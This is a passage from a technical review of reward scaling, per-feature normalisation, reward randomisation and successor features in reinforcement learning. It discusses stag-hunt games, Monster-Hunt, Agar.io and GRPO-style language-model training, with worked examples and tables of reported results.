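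Pop-Art, a method from 2016, adapts the critic to changes in the scale of the returns. The critic's last layer predicts a normalised return n, and the estimate is μ + σn, where μ and σ are the current mean and standard deviation of the returns. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer to keep the estimate the same, which preserves what the critic has learned. If μ goes from 0 to 50 and σ from 1 to 10, an estimate of 60 corresponds to n = 60 before the change and n = 1 after it. If one critic serves many weight vectors, the designer may need a separate μ and σ for each.

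DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system designed to work on many tasks with the same settings, compresses large values with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

This compression turns 2 into 1.10 and 20 into 3.04, so a tenfold difference becomes less than threefold. It needs no running statistics, but it distorts averages. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the average return is 10, but a critic trained to predict the average compressed return would learn 1.52, which corresponds to a return of 3.6. The error is largest for rare, valuable events, such as joint catches early in training. PPO uses the critic's estimates to compute advantages, so the error can also affect the policy.

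DreamerV3 divides the advantages by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. A lower limit on this distance stops tiny advantages from becoming huge, but it means the method is not scale-invariant when rewards are so small that the distance falls below the limit.

Adkins and colleagues compared such methods in 4.3 million PPO runs on simulated robots. They defined sensitivity as the tuned score (the average score with the best settings for each environment) minus the average score with the best settings shared by all environments. The methods that raised the tuned score also raised sensitivity, and the others had little effect on the tuned score. A designer who uses the same settings for every draw benefits from a method only if it raises the tuned score by more than it raises sensitivity.

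Two other studies show that the effect of scaling depends on the algorithm and the schedule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust a genetic algorithm while it ran. Dividing the reward by the problem size clearly helped DDQN, which picks actions directly from its value estimates, but hardly helped PPO, which did badly either way. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gradually increased the rewards during training and improved results on many Atari games and simulated robots. They attribute this to larger rewards giving recent experience more influence and keeping more of the network's units active. The gains depended on choosing a suitable rate of increase.

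### When the rewards barely vary

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation can also destabilise training. Suppose a Monster-Hunt batch under [5, 0, 0] contains no joint catches. Every reward is zero, and the advantages consist only of small errors in the critic's estimates. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, standardising multiplies them by 1,000, and the policy gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. The entropy bonus can't prevent this because it isn't scaled up with the errors. With raw advantages, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 would have outweighed the errors and kept the agents exploring.

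*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models. The minimum noise in the standardised policy gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the standard deviation of the reward falls to a tenth of its value and nothing else changes, the minimum noise rises a hundredfold.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in language models trained on mathematics problems. On easy problems, the models soon answered almost everything correctly, so the rewards became nearly identical and dividing by their standard deviation made training unstable. Subtracting the mean without dividing worked better. On hard problems, the rewards kept varying, and whether they were divided made little difference. Subtracting the mean reward for the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch was more robust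 in both cases.

*ViRA* (2026) shows that a batch-wide divisor cancels a factor common to the whole batch, but generally not factors that differ within it. If half the episodes in a batch use the weight vector [5, 0, 0] and half use [0.5, 0, 0], the first half still has advantages about ten times larger after the division. Training a separate policy for each vector avoids this.

### Normalising each feature separately

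The methods described so far rescale the total reward, which leaves the balance between features unchanged. Researchers who train language models on several rewards at once have studied that balance closely. They often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

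If the designer adds the rewards together before normalising, the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

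For a linear reward, σᵢ is the absolute value of the weight times the standard deviation of the feature, so a joint catch that almost never happens has little influence on most updates, even with a weight of 5. This may be fine, since the designer asked for the weighted sum, but it does harm when the variation is mostly noise or a feature's units are arbitrary.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of noise in a problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. The rewards had nearly the same average for any given action, but their noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward carried the least information about which action was best, yet it dominated the updates, and GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all.

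Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Another language model rated the trained model's translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. This rose to 68.8% when the researchers standardised each reward before adding them.

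Standardising each feature's reward after multiplying it by its random weight removes the weight's size and keeps only its sign. With three features and no zero weights, every draw would reduce to one of eight combinations of signs, and the weights [5, 2, −2] would have exactly the same effect on training as [1, 4, −3].

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by standardising each reward before applying the weights. It then standardises the weighted sum over the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't increase the size of the advantages. The effective weight of a feature is then wᵢ/σᵢ, which changes during training as σᵢ does. For example, two features with weights of 5 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 have effective weights of 50 and 5. If the first standard deviation later rises to 0.4, the effective weights become 12.5 and 5, so their ratio falls from 10 to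 2.5 even though the chosen weights are still 5 and 2.

Training therefore no longer optimises a fixed weighted sum. As *BalCapRL* (2026) points out, two responses with the same weighted total can get different advantages. The weight regions from the earlier geometry can't be used to predict which policy this kind of training will find, though the resulting policy can still be scored correctly by a dot product with the original weights.

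Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a small language model that learned to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
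| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The complete failure on format probably comes from the different ranges. When all responses in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a small difference in format, making it comparable to the differences in other groups. Without the division, it stays small compared with the differences in groups where correctness varies. The division was therefore useful here, although it destabilised training on easy mathematics problems.

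GDPO's gains over GRPO can also look larger than they are. In a mathematics experiment, the same researchers used one reward for correct answers and another for responses under 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, GRPO reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO kept it at 29.4%. GDPO made the responses much shorter and avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by the length reward, but it did not make the model better at these problems.

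*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, so dividing by its standard deviation amplifies noise. For example, if each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies the sum by about seven. GDPO avoids this when it standardises each reward separately, but its last step again divides by the standard deviation of a sum. *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers a correction for that step but does not claim that it always improves on GDPO.

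Normalising can even make a feature influential when it has no effect on the best policy. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies shaping rewards whose sum over an episode stays small because gains and losses cancel. If the algorithm divides by the spread of the individual step rewards, those gains and losses still count in full. When they dominate the spread, the division cancels the shaping weight, so moderately reducing that weight doesn't help, and the other rewards have little influence.

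Changing the weights doesn't always change behaviour. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The weights had a more predictable effect once the model could earn the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this condition also raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Whether a response is both short and correct is another yes-or-no feature, so the reward is still linear in the weights.

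## Training a separate policy for each weight vector

The simplest way to search the space is to train new policies for every weight vector and keep the ones that do best in the original game. Tang and colleagues call their version reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG). They designed it for games with several Nash equilibria, where ordinary training keeps converging to a poor one.

### The algorithm

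The designer chooses the features, the bound C_max, the number of draws N and a way to score policies in the original game. RPG then has five steps:

1. Draw N weight vectors.
2. For each vector, train a new set of agents on the reward φ · w with a policy-gradient method such as PPO. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at once.
3. Let each set of agents play the original game, and keep the set with the best score.
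4. Hold the policies of that set fixed and train only their critics on the original reward.
5. Train the policies and the critics together on the original reward.

The score in step 3 can be any mix of the players' returns. Tang and colleagues used the first player's return, because every equilibrium they found gave both players the same payoff. In a game whose equilibria favour different players, the designer would have to decide how much each player's return counts.

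Step 4, the critic warm-up, is necessary because the critic has learned to predict returns under the drawn weights. Suppose the best pair of Monster-Hunt agents came from the weights [5, 0, 5], under which meeting the monster alone earns 5 points instead of losing 2. If the pair averages discounted totals of 4 joint catches, 1 apple and 2 solo encounters, its return is 30 under those weights but only 18 in the original game. The critic's estimate at the start of an episode is therefore 12 points too high. Most actions would look worse than the baseline, and the updates would make the newly found behaviour less likely. Standardising the advantages removes the average error, but the critic would still overrate states that lead to solo encounters and underrate those that lead to apples.

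Tang and colleagues report that the warm-up makes fine-tuning much more stable. If the reward were linear and the critic predicted the discounted total of each feature separately, a dot product with the original weights would give the new estimate immediately.

The fine-tuning in step 5 lets the policies settle into an equilibrium of the original game. The noise in policy-gradient updates can also move the agents from a fairly good strategy to a better one nearby.

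### How the reward selects an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the starting policies help determine which one training reaches. The starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that existing convergence results for policy gradients cover only policies that start close to a stable equilibrium. These results don't determine where training ends when it starts elsewhere.

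Changing the payoffs changes the basins. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, show this for the stag hunt. Let a be each player's payoff if both choose stag, and d their payoff if both choose hare. If the choices differ, the player who chose hare gets b and the one who chose stag gets c. Stag is the better choice if the partner chooses it with a probability above

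p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

The payoffs b and c never occur at either equilibrium, but they still affect the threshold. A designer can therefore change where training ends by changing rewards that the trained agents will never receive. If p* is above one half, the equilibrium where both choose hare has the larger basin, and game theorists call it risk-dominant.

Peysakhovich and Lerer made agents prosocial, meaning that each agent maximises a mix of its own reward and its partner's. They proved that making even one of the two agents prosocial enlarges the basin of joint stag hunting. In the version described earlier, with a = 4, b = 3, c = −50 and d = 1, a selfish agent's p* is 51/52, or 98.1%. An agent that weighs both rewards equally gets (3 − 50)/2 = −23.5 whenever the two agents' choices differ, so its p* is 24.5/52, or 47.1%.

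Tang and colleagues found that reward sharing, a special case of changing the reward, was not enough in longer games. This may be because it doesn't lower the threshold for hunting far enough. In the single-choice version of Monster-Hunt with shared rewards, a hunter whose partner eats an apple gets (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, and so does the partner. The threshold falls from 57% to 2/7, about 29%, whereas the weights [5, 0, 0] reduce it to zero. Two untrained agents usually meet at the monster less than 29% of the time.

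### The chance that direct training finds the stag equilibrium

Tang and colleagues analyse policy-gradient training in the stag hunt with two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose stag. Player 1's expected payoff is

U₁ = aθ₁θ₂ + cθ₁(1 − θ₂) + b(1 − θ₁)θ₂ + d(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂).

Its derivative with respect to θ₁ is

(a − b)θ₂ − (d − c)(1 − θ₂),

which equals 52θ₂ − 51 for the payoffs above. Player 1 therefore moves towards stag only while θ₂ is above 51/52, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed.

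Their first theorem writes a − b as ε(d − c), with ε between 0 and 1, and assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ start at random values between 0 and 1. The probability that training reaches the stag equilibrium is then at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Here ε = 1/51, which gives the bound of 3.8% mentioned earlier. This is the probability that at least one player starts above 51/52.

One player above the threshold is usually not enough for both to end up choosing stag. If θ₁ = 0.99 and θ₂ = 0.5, player 2's gradient is 52 × 0.99 − 51 = 0.48, a weak push towards stag. Player 1's is 52 × 0.5 − 51 = −25, a strong push towards hare. Player 1 soon drops below the threshold, and both players end up choosing hare.

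We can work out the exact probability if both players follow their gradients at the same time in very small steps. Let u = θ₁ − 51/52 and v = θ₂ − 51/52. Then

du/dt = 52v and dv/dt = 52u.

Adding the two equations gives d(u + v)/dt = 52(u + v), so u + v moves away from zero in whichever direction it started. Subtracting them shows that the difference between u and v shrinks. The players therefore reach stag if u + v starts above zero, that is, if θ₁ + θ₂ starts above 102/52, or about 1.96.

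The possible starts fill a square with sides of length 1, and the successful ones form a small triangle in one corner. Its two short sides have length 2/52, so its area is 2/52², or 0.074%. The general formula is

2ε² / (1 + ε)².

The true chance is thus about one-fiftieth of the bound. A designer would need about 4,050 restarts for a 95% chance of success, while the bound implies only that at least 78 are needed. The chance also shrinks with the square of ε, so restarts become impractical faster than the theorem implies as ε decreases.

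Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four versions of the game that differed only in c, using ten random seeds:

| Payoff c for choosing stag alone | Threshold p* | Upper bound from the theorem | Exact chance with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.074% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.019% |

The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell. Ten seeds are too few to measure probabilities this small. The theorem assumes that starting policies are spread uniformly, but neural networks tend to start with roughly equal probabilities for all actions. Restarts therefore vary even less, and nearly all of them begin far from the successful corner.

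### What random payoffs change

Tang and colleagues state in their second theorem that N runs on random payoffs all miss the stag equilibrium with probability at most 0.6^N. The success rate of 37.5% per draw worked out earlier gives an exact probability of 0.625^N for small steps. After ten draws, the chance of failure is 0.9% instead of 0.6%, a small difference in practice.

The proof wrongly assumes that a run can fail only if at least one player's first update points towards hare. This has probability 59.1%, which the proof rounds up to 0.6. But if a < b and c > d, each player does best by choosing the opposite of its partner, and a run can fail even when both first updates point towards stag. For example, with a = d = 0 and b = c = 1, starts of θ₁ = 0.3 and θ₂ = 0.4 both rise at first, but then player 1 turns back to hare while player 2 continues to stag. The proof counts 68% of runs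 in these games as failures, but all of them fail. It also counts 68% in games where each player does best by matching the other, but only half of those runs fail, so the two errors partly cancel.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The success rate per draw doesn't depend on ε, because the random payoffs are independent of the original ones. With c = −50, a draw is about 500 times as likely to succeed as a restart, and a larger penalty would widen the gap.

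The policies must also stay at the stag equilibrium when training returns to the original payoffs. Their probabilities of choosing stag must average more than 98.1%, or the updates will lead them back to hare. If each policy chose stag 97% of the time after training on the drawn payoffs, fine-tuning would undo the cooperation the search had found.

In an experiment with ten rounds per episode, agents trained on the payoffs [4, 0, 0, 0], in the order a, b, c, d, exceeded this threshold. Tang and colleagues report that these agents scored an average of 74.8 in the original game, while agents trained on it directly scored 20. The scores match the two players' combined payoffs, which total 80 if both always choose stag and 20 if both always choose hare. Each round in which the players' choices differ lowers the combined score by 55 points compared with a round in which both choose stag. If such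 rounds explain the whole shortfall from 80, they make up about 1% of all rounds, so each player chose stag about 99.5% of the time.

One result in the same experiment doesn't fit the stated payoffs. Under [4, 1, 4, 0], stag earns 4 whatever the partner does and hare earns at most 1, so both players should learn stag and score close to 80. The reported score is −453, which means the players nearly always made different choices. Swapping the two middle payoffs would explain this score, so the payoffs may be listed in the wrong order.

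### Results in Monster-Hunt and Escalation

In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues found that RPG reached a clearly higher reward than six other methods. Three were plain policy-gradient training, training with shared rewards, and the best of as many independent runs as RPG had draws. The other three encouraged exploration: the count-based bonus described earlier; MAVEN, an exploration method for teams of agents; and DIAYN, which trains a set of policies to behave in recognisably different ways without using the game's reward. They used DIAYN much like RPG, training ten policies and then fine-tuning the pair that did best in the original game, but they left out the critic warm-up.

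The comparison with DIAYN is especially useful because it helps separate the effect of varied behaviour from that of varied rewards, although the missing warm-up may have put DIAYN at a disadvantage. DIAYN also started fine-tuning from the best of a varied set of policies, but that set didn't lead to the best strategy. Ten policies can differ in where they go on the grid without any two of them hunting together.

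RPG found two kinds of cooperation. In the weaker one, both agents go to a corner and wait for the monster. In the stronger one, they meet first, then chase the monster side by side and catch it more often. The weights [5, 0, 2] usually produced waiting and occasionally chasing, depending on the random seed. The weights [5, 0, 5] produced chasing more reliably. Whichever vector performed best, the full procedure with fine-tuning always produced chasing.

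Agents trained with the weights [5, 0, 5] learn to cooperate, even though the reward for meeting the monster alone is the same as for catching it together. When one agent meets the monster alone, the monster reappears elsewhere and the other agent gets nothing, whereas a joint catch rewards both. Each agent therefore gains by being present at every encounter, and is not penalized for arriving first. When the agents then face the original weights, they already stay close to each other and to the monster, so they rarely incur the penalty for meeting it alone.

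The method also worked with three agents, which learned to cooperate strongly and earned substantially more reward than with plain training or the best of several runs. The weight vector didn't need more entries because all agents share the same weights.

In Escalation, the agents score by staying together on a lit square that moves. If one agent leaves after L joint steps, the other loses 0.9L. Leaving together after any number of steps is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is never to leave.

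A calculation that ignores later rewards shows why the agents stop early. Following the light is better than leaving if the partner also follows with a probability above

0.9L / (1 + 0.9L).

This figure is 47% after one joint step, 90% after ten and 95% after twenty. An untrained partner chooses among four directions at random, so it follows the light only about a quarter of the time, and the agents learn to leave before they learn to follow.

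Changing the original weights from [1, −0.9] to [1, 0] removes the penalty, so following is better at any probability above zero. Agents trained on [1, 0] reached the best possible payoff in the original game without fine-tuning. Other weight vectors produced agents that cooperated for different numbers of steps.

A designer could probably have guessed this solution by removing the penalty that discourages cooperation. The helpful vectors in Monster-Hunt also all remove the penalty for meeting the monster alone and the reward for apples. The experiments show that changing the reward works much better than adding exploration. But the weights look hand-picked, so the results don't measure how well a random search would do.

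### Results in Agar.io

The Agar.io experiments are a harder test. Two learning agents share the dish with five smaller scripted cells, which move faster than the agents and flee when one comes near. One agent can hardly catch them alone, but two can surround them. To do so, the agents must stay close to each other, which lets the larger one eat its partner for a big immediate bonus.

Direct training first leads to some joint hunting. Then one agent happens to eat the other, the bonus reinforces the attack, and both learn to keep apart. Tang and colleagues tested the standard version of the game, which penalises losing mass, and an aggressive version, which doesn't. The table gives average rewards and standard deviations over three seeds:

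| Method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 3.6 ± 0.1 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar observations | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 3.2 ± 0.2 |
| Best of several independent runs | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| Best drawn weights, no fine-tuning | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Best drawn weights, fine-tuned | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 8.9 ± 0.3 |

In the standard version, most of the improvement over direct training comes from repeating the training several times and keeping the best result. The drawn weights add nothing to this before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. In the aggressive version, extra runs don't help, but the drawn weights nearly double the reward, and fine-tuning raises it to more than two and a half times that of the best independent run.

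The best vector in the standard version was [1, 1], which keeps the bonus for eating the partner but splits all rewards equally, so eating the partner brings no net gain. Fine-tuning reduced joint catches from 2.2 to 2.0 per episode and raised solo catches from 0.4 to 0.7. The agents earned more by sometimes hunting alone, so the most cooperative policy was not the best one.

The same vector has a different effect in the aggressive version. Since losing mass carries no penalty, the pair gains whenever one agent eats the other. The smaller agent learns to wait in a corner until the larger one comes to eat it, a strategy that Tang and colleagues call Sacrifice. With [0.5, 1], some runs produced a more elaborate strategy called Perpetual, in which one agent splits into several cells, lets the other eat some of them, and then hunts until it has grown again. The agents later swap roles, and the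 cycle can continue indefinitely.

The best vector in the aggressive version was [0, 0], which removes the bonus for eating the partner and doesn't share rewards. With these weights, the agents have no reason to attack each other, so they can hunt side by side safely. When fine-tuning restores the bonus, they keep hunting together and also begin to feed each other. Joint catches rose from 1.6 to 2.0 per episode, and the number of times one agent ate a cell of the other rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The resulting strategy is better under the original reward, partly because the agents hunt better and partly because they pass the same mass back and forth, which this version rewards each time.

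These results also required more training than a single run. Tang and colleagues trained on the drawn weights for 40 million steps, warmed up the critic for 3 million and fine-tuned for 17 million. They gave direct training and the novelty bonus the same total of 60 million steps. If the 40 million steps apply to each vector separately, the standard version used 180 million steps, including the run with the original weights. The best of several independent runs is therefore the fairest comparison. A single policy that took the weights as an input would have needed less training, but when they tried this in Agar.io, the policy behaved almost the same under all weights.

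### Learning to respond to different partners

The policies that lose in step 3 can still be useful as training partners. Tang and colleagues trained another agent whose partner changed at random between episodes. The agent's policy never received the partner's identity, so it had a memory and had to infer what kind of partner it had from the partner's behaviour. The critic did receive the identity during training, which made returns easier to predict.

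In Monster-Hunt, this agent was trained with partners from four weight vectors and tested with partners from four others. It averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples per episode with a partner that sought joint catches, but 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples with a partner that only ate apples, so it had clearly learned to adapt to these two. With a partner that always approached the monster, it averaged 16.3 joint catches with a standard deviation of 19.2, so the three seeds must have produced agents with very different responses.

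In Agar.io, the partner changed its behaviour halfway through the episode. When it switched from competitive to cooperative, the adaptive agent earned 2.5 points in the second half, compared with 3.6 for a specialist in cooperation and 1.1 for a specialist in competition. The adaptive agent's gain over the competition specialist was a little over half of what a perfect reaction to the switch would have achieved. When the partner switched the other way, the adaptive agent earned 0.7, almost as much as the competition specialist's 0.8.

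The results in the repeated stag hunt are less convincing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive agent exploited all four hand-written partners. It chose stag in 9.3 of 10 rounds with a partner that always chose stag, but also in 3.6 of 10 rounds with a partner that always chose hare. If the test used the original payoffs, each choice of stag with the second partner earned the agent 51 points less than hare would have. Under those payoffs, with a partner that chooses at random, hare earns 2 points per round on average and stag loses 23, yet the agent chose stag more than half the time.

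### Reaching other equilibria without changing the weights

Changing the learning rule, rather than the reward, can also alter the basins of attraction. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents that account for how their current behaviour will influence their partner's later updates. In a milder stag hunt, this raised the share of starting policies that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. The correction also shifts the point where training settles, so Shcherbinin and colleagues phase it out once the agents are cooperating, much as RPG returns to the original reward. The learning rate can matter too. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, gradual updates enlarge the basin of a cooperative equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

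Reward-switching policy optimisation (RSPO) is a more direct rival, because its developers tested it against RPG. RSPO trains policies one after another and requires each to differ from all the earlier ones (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*). After each episode, the algorithm computes how likely the earlier policies were to take the same actions. If the episode is unlikely enough under all of them, the agent learns from the original reward. Otherwise it ignores that reward and receives a bonus for behaving differently. The designer doesn't have to know which features make up the reward.

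Zhou and colleagues let each method train 20 policies in Monster-Hunt. RSPO found apple eating, waiting in a corner, waiting at an edge and chasing the monster. RPG found all of these except waiting at an edge. Plain restarts found only apple eating. RPG missed waiting at an edge because none of its features records where the agents are. A weight vector can therefore reward waiting at an edge more than waiting in a corner only through small differences in how often the agents catch the monster. Missing this strategy doesn't lower the best score, since chasing is better than either kind of waiting, but it matters to a designer who wants as many different strategies as possible.

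In Escalation, RSPO reached permanent cooperation with its second policy and found an average of 7.7 different equilibria over ten policies. Zhou and colleagues report that a simpler version of RSPO did about as well as RPG, so knowing the reward's features isn't necessary in these games, although it can save work. An evolutionary method found ten equilibria in Escalation when Zhou and colleagues set it to sort policies by the number of joint steps. RSPO must finish one policy before starting the next, whereas RPG can train on all its weight vectors at once.

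RSPO's measure of difference has a weakness, however. In a football game, a player far from the ball can move at random without affecting the match, and the algorithm would count this as a new strategy. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, therefore compare the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they take. Their method, state-based intrinsic-reward policy optimisation (SIPO), also trains policies one at a time. They counted distinct passing patterns among four policies in three football scenarios, averaged over three seeds:

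| Method | Three attackers against one defender | Counterattack | Corner kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent restarts | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SIPO, learned distance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Fu and colleagues didn't test reward randomisation, and we can't infer from RSPO's results how well it would do. RSPO found more strategies than restarts did in Monster-Hunt, but fewer in two of the three football scenarios. Restarts work well when different random seeds lead to different strategies, but fail in games like the stag hunt, where nearly every run reaches the same equilibrium.

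Requiring policies to differ can also lower their scores. On a simulated humanoid robot, Fu and colleagues measured an average return of about 5,300 for ordinary PPO, 3,800 for SIPO and 1,500 for RSPO. RPG avoids this loss for its final policy by scoring every candidate on the original reward and then training only on that reward. It does not correct the other policies in the set this way, so they may play the original game very badly.

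## Training one policy for all weight vectors

Separate training runs are wasteful because the agents have to learn the same basics each time. In Monster-Hunt, every pair of agents must learn how the monster moves, whatever their reward weights. A reward-conditioned policy avoids this repetition by using a single network that takes the weight vector as an extra input. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws new weights, passes them to the policy and the critic, and uses them to compute the rewards. After training, the designer can set the weights by hand and see how the policy behaves. Searching 1,000 weight vectors then takes 1,000 sets of test episodes but only one training run.

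Training maximises the average of J(π_w, w) over the draws, where π_w is the network's behaviour when its input is w. In theory the designer gives up nothing, because a large enough network can behave differently for every w. In practice the network may ignore the weights. Its feature expectations μ(π) are then the same for every draw, and its average return is

E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π).

A network that ignores the reward weights can do no better than follow the best policy for the average weight vector. How much return it loses depends on how the designer draws the weights. In the four-policy example, non-negative weights that add up to 1 average (0.5, 0.5). A network that always behaves like B averages a return of 3, while one that picks the best policy for each draw averages 3.25, only 8% more. If the designer instead draws directions uniformly from a circle, the average weight vector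 is zero. A network that ignores the weights then averages 0, while one that uses them well averages 2.28. When the range of weights is narrow, a network therefore gains little return by responding to them.

### Successor features

A conditioned network has to learn how behaviour should change with the weights. Successor features reduce what it has to learn, because the value of a fixed policy is the dot product of its successor features and the weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for agents whose reward changes while the world stays the same. One of their examples is a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary.

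The successor features ψ_π(s, a) are the expected discounted feature totals when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. They satisfy the recursion

ψ_π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a) + γ ψ_π(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state. This is the usual equation for the value of an action, with the feature vector in place of the reward. Any algorithm that learns values can therefore learn ψ, although it has to predict d numbers for each action instead of one. The value of the action under any weights is then

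Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w.

Suppose an agent passes two junctions. It can take 3 apples, 1 pear or nothing at the first, and 1 apple, 3 pears or nothing at the second. If the features count apples and pears and there is no discounting, the four policies from the earlier example give the corners of the achievable set. A takes apples twice, B takes 3 apples and then 3 pears, C takes pears twice, and O takes nothing.

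The designer has trained only A and C. C would never take apples at the first junction, but its successor features still cover that action. They are (3, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 3), because C would go on to take 3 pears. Under the weights (1, 1), the agent can compare all its options at the first junction:

| First action | Value if it then follows A | Value if it then follows C |
|---|---|---|
| Take 3 apples | 4 | 6 |
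| Take 1 pear | 2 | 4 |
| Take nothing | 1 | 3 |

### Choosing the best action across stored policies

Under Barreto and colleagues' rule, generalised policy improvement, the agent takes the action in each state that has the highest value under any stored policy. Here it takes the apples, then compares again at the second junction and takes the pears. It behaves like B and scores 6, although A and C each score 4 and nobody trained a policy on (1, 1). Under (−1, −1) the same rule produces O. Alegre and colleagues used this rule in the robot-arm comparison described earlier.

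Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, if the value estimates are exact. If the estimates are off by up to ε, the policy can be worse than the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 could lower the policy's value by up to 20 points relative to the best stored policy, so the guarantee is weak when neural networks estimate the values. The method still clearly outperformed the alternatives in their experiments on a series of navigation tasks and a simulated two-joint arm.

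The rule can also miss the best policy, because it scores each action as if the agent would follow a single stored policy from then on. Suppose the agent must first choose between the path with the two junctions and a basket holding 2 apples and 3 pears. Under (1, 1), A and C would each score 4 on the path, so the agent takes the basket and gets 5, although it would have collected 6 on the path.

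The methods described so far train each stored policy separately. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaces the stored set with one network, ψ(s, a, z). The input z is a weight vector that identifies the policy suited to it, and the dot product of ψ(s, a, z) with w gives that policy's value under w. The agent can try several values of z and take the action with the highest value under w. If it tries only z = w, the method reduces to an ordinary value function conditioned on the weights, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes. Trying other values helps when the network has learned a neighbouring policy better than the one for w.

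### Using easier rewards to learn a harder one

Successor features can also help a team of agents learn to cooperate. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common method in which each agent learns its own value for each action, and the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. Each agent can then choose its action alone, but the team often fails at tasks where an agent is penalized for making an attempt without the others.

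In their simplest example, two agents stand next to a prey. They gain r if both try to catch it and lose p if only one does. Let q be the probability that the partner tries. Ignoring later rewards, trying earns rq − p(1 − q). Not trying earns −pq, since the partner may still try alone. Trying is therefore better when

r > p(1/q − 2).

Each agent starts by choosing among three actions at random, so q = 1/3 and the team learns to cooperate only if r is greater than p. With r = 1 and p = 4, q would have to exceed 44%. Once q is above one half, no penalty is large enough to discourage an agent from trying.

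A team that first learns under a small penalty will try to cooperate more often, which makes a larger penalty learnable. UneVEn uses this effect by drawing weight vectors from a normal distribution centred on the original weights and learning successor features for all of them with one network. In the version that worked best, the agents often act on whichever vector has the highest estimated value, which is usually one whose task they have already learned. The probability of acting on the original weights rises from 30% to 100% early in training. The method needs no separate fine-tuning stage because it trains on the original reward from the start. However, the sampled weights stay close to the original ones, so they help only if a similar reward is easier to learn.

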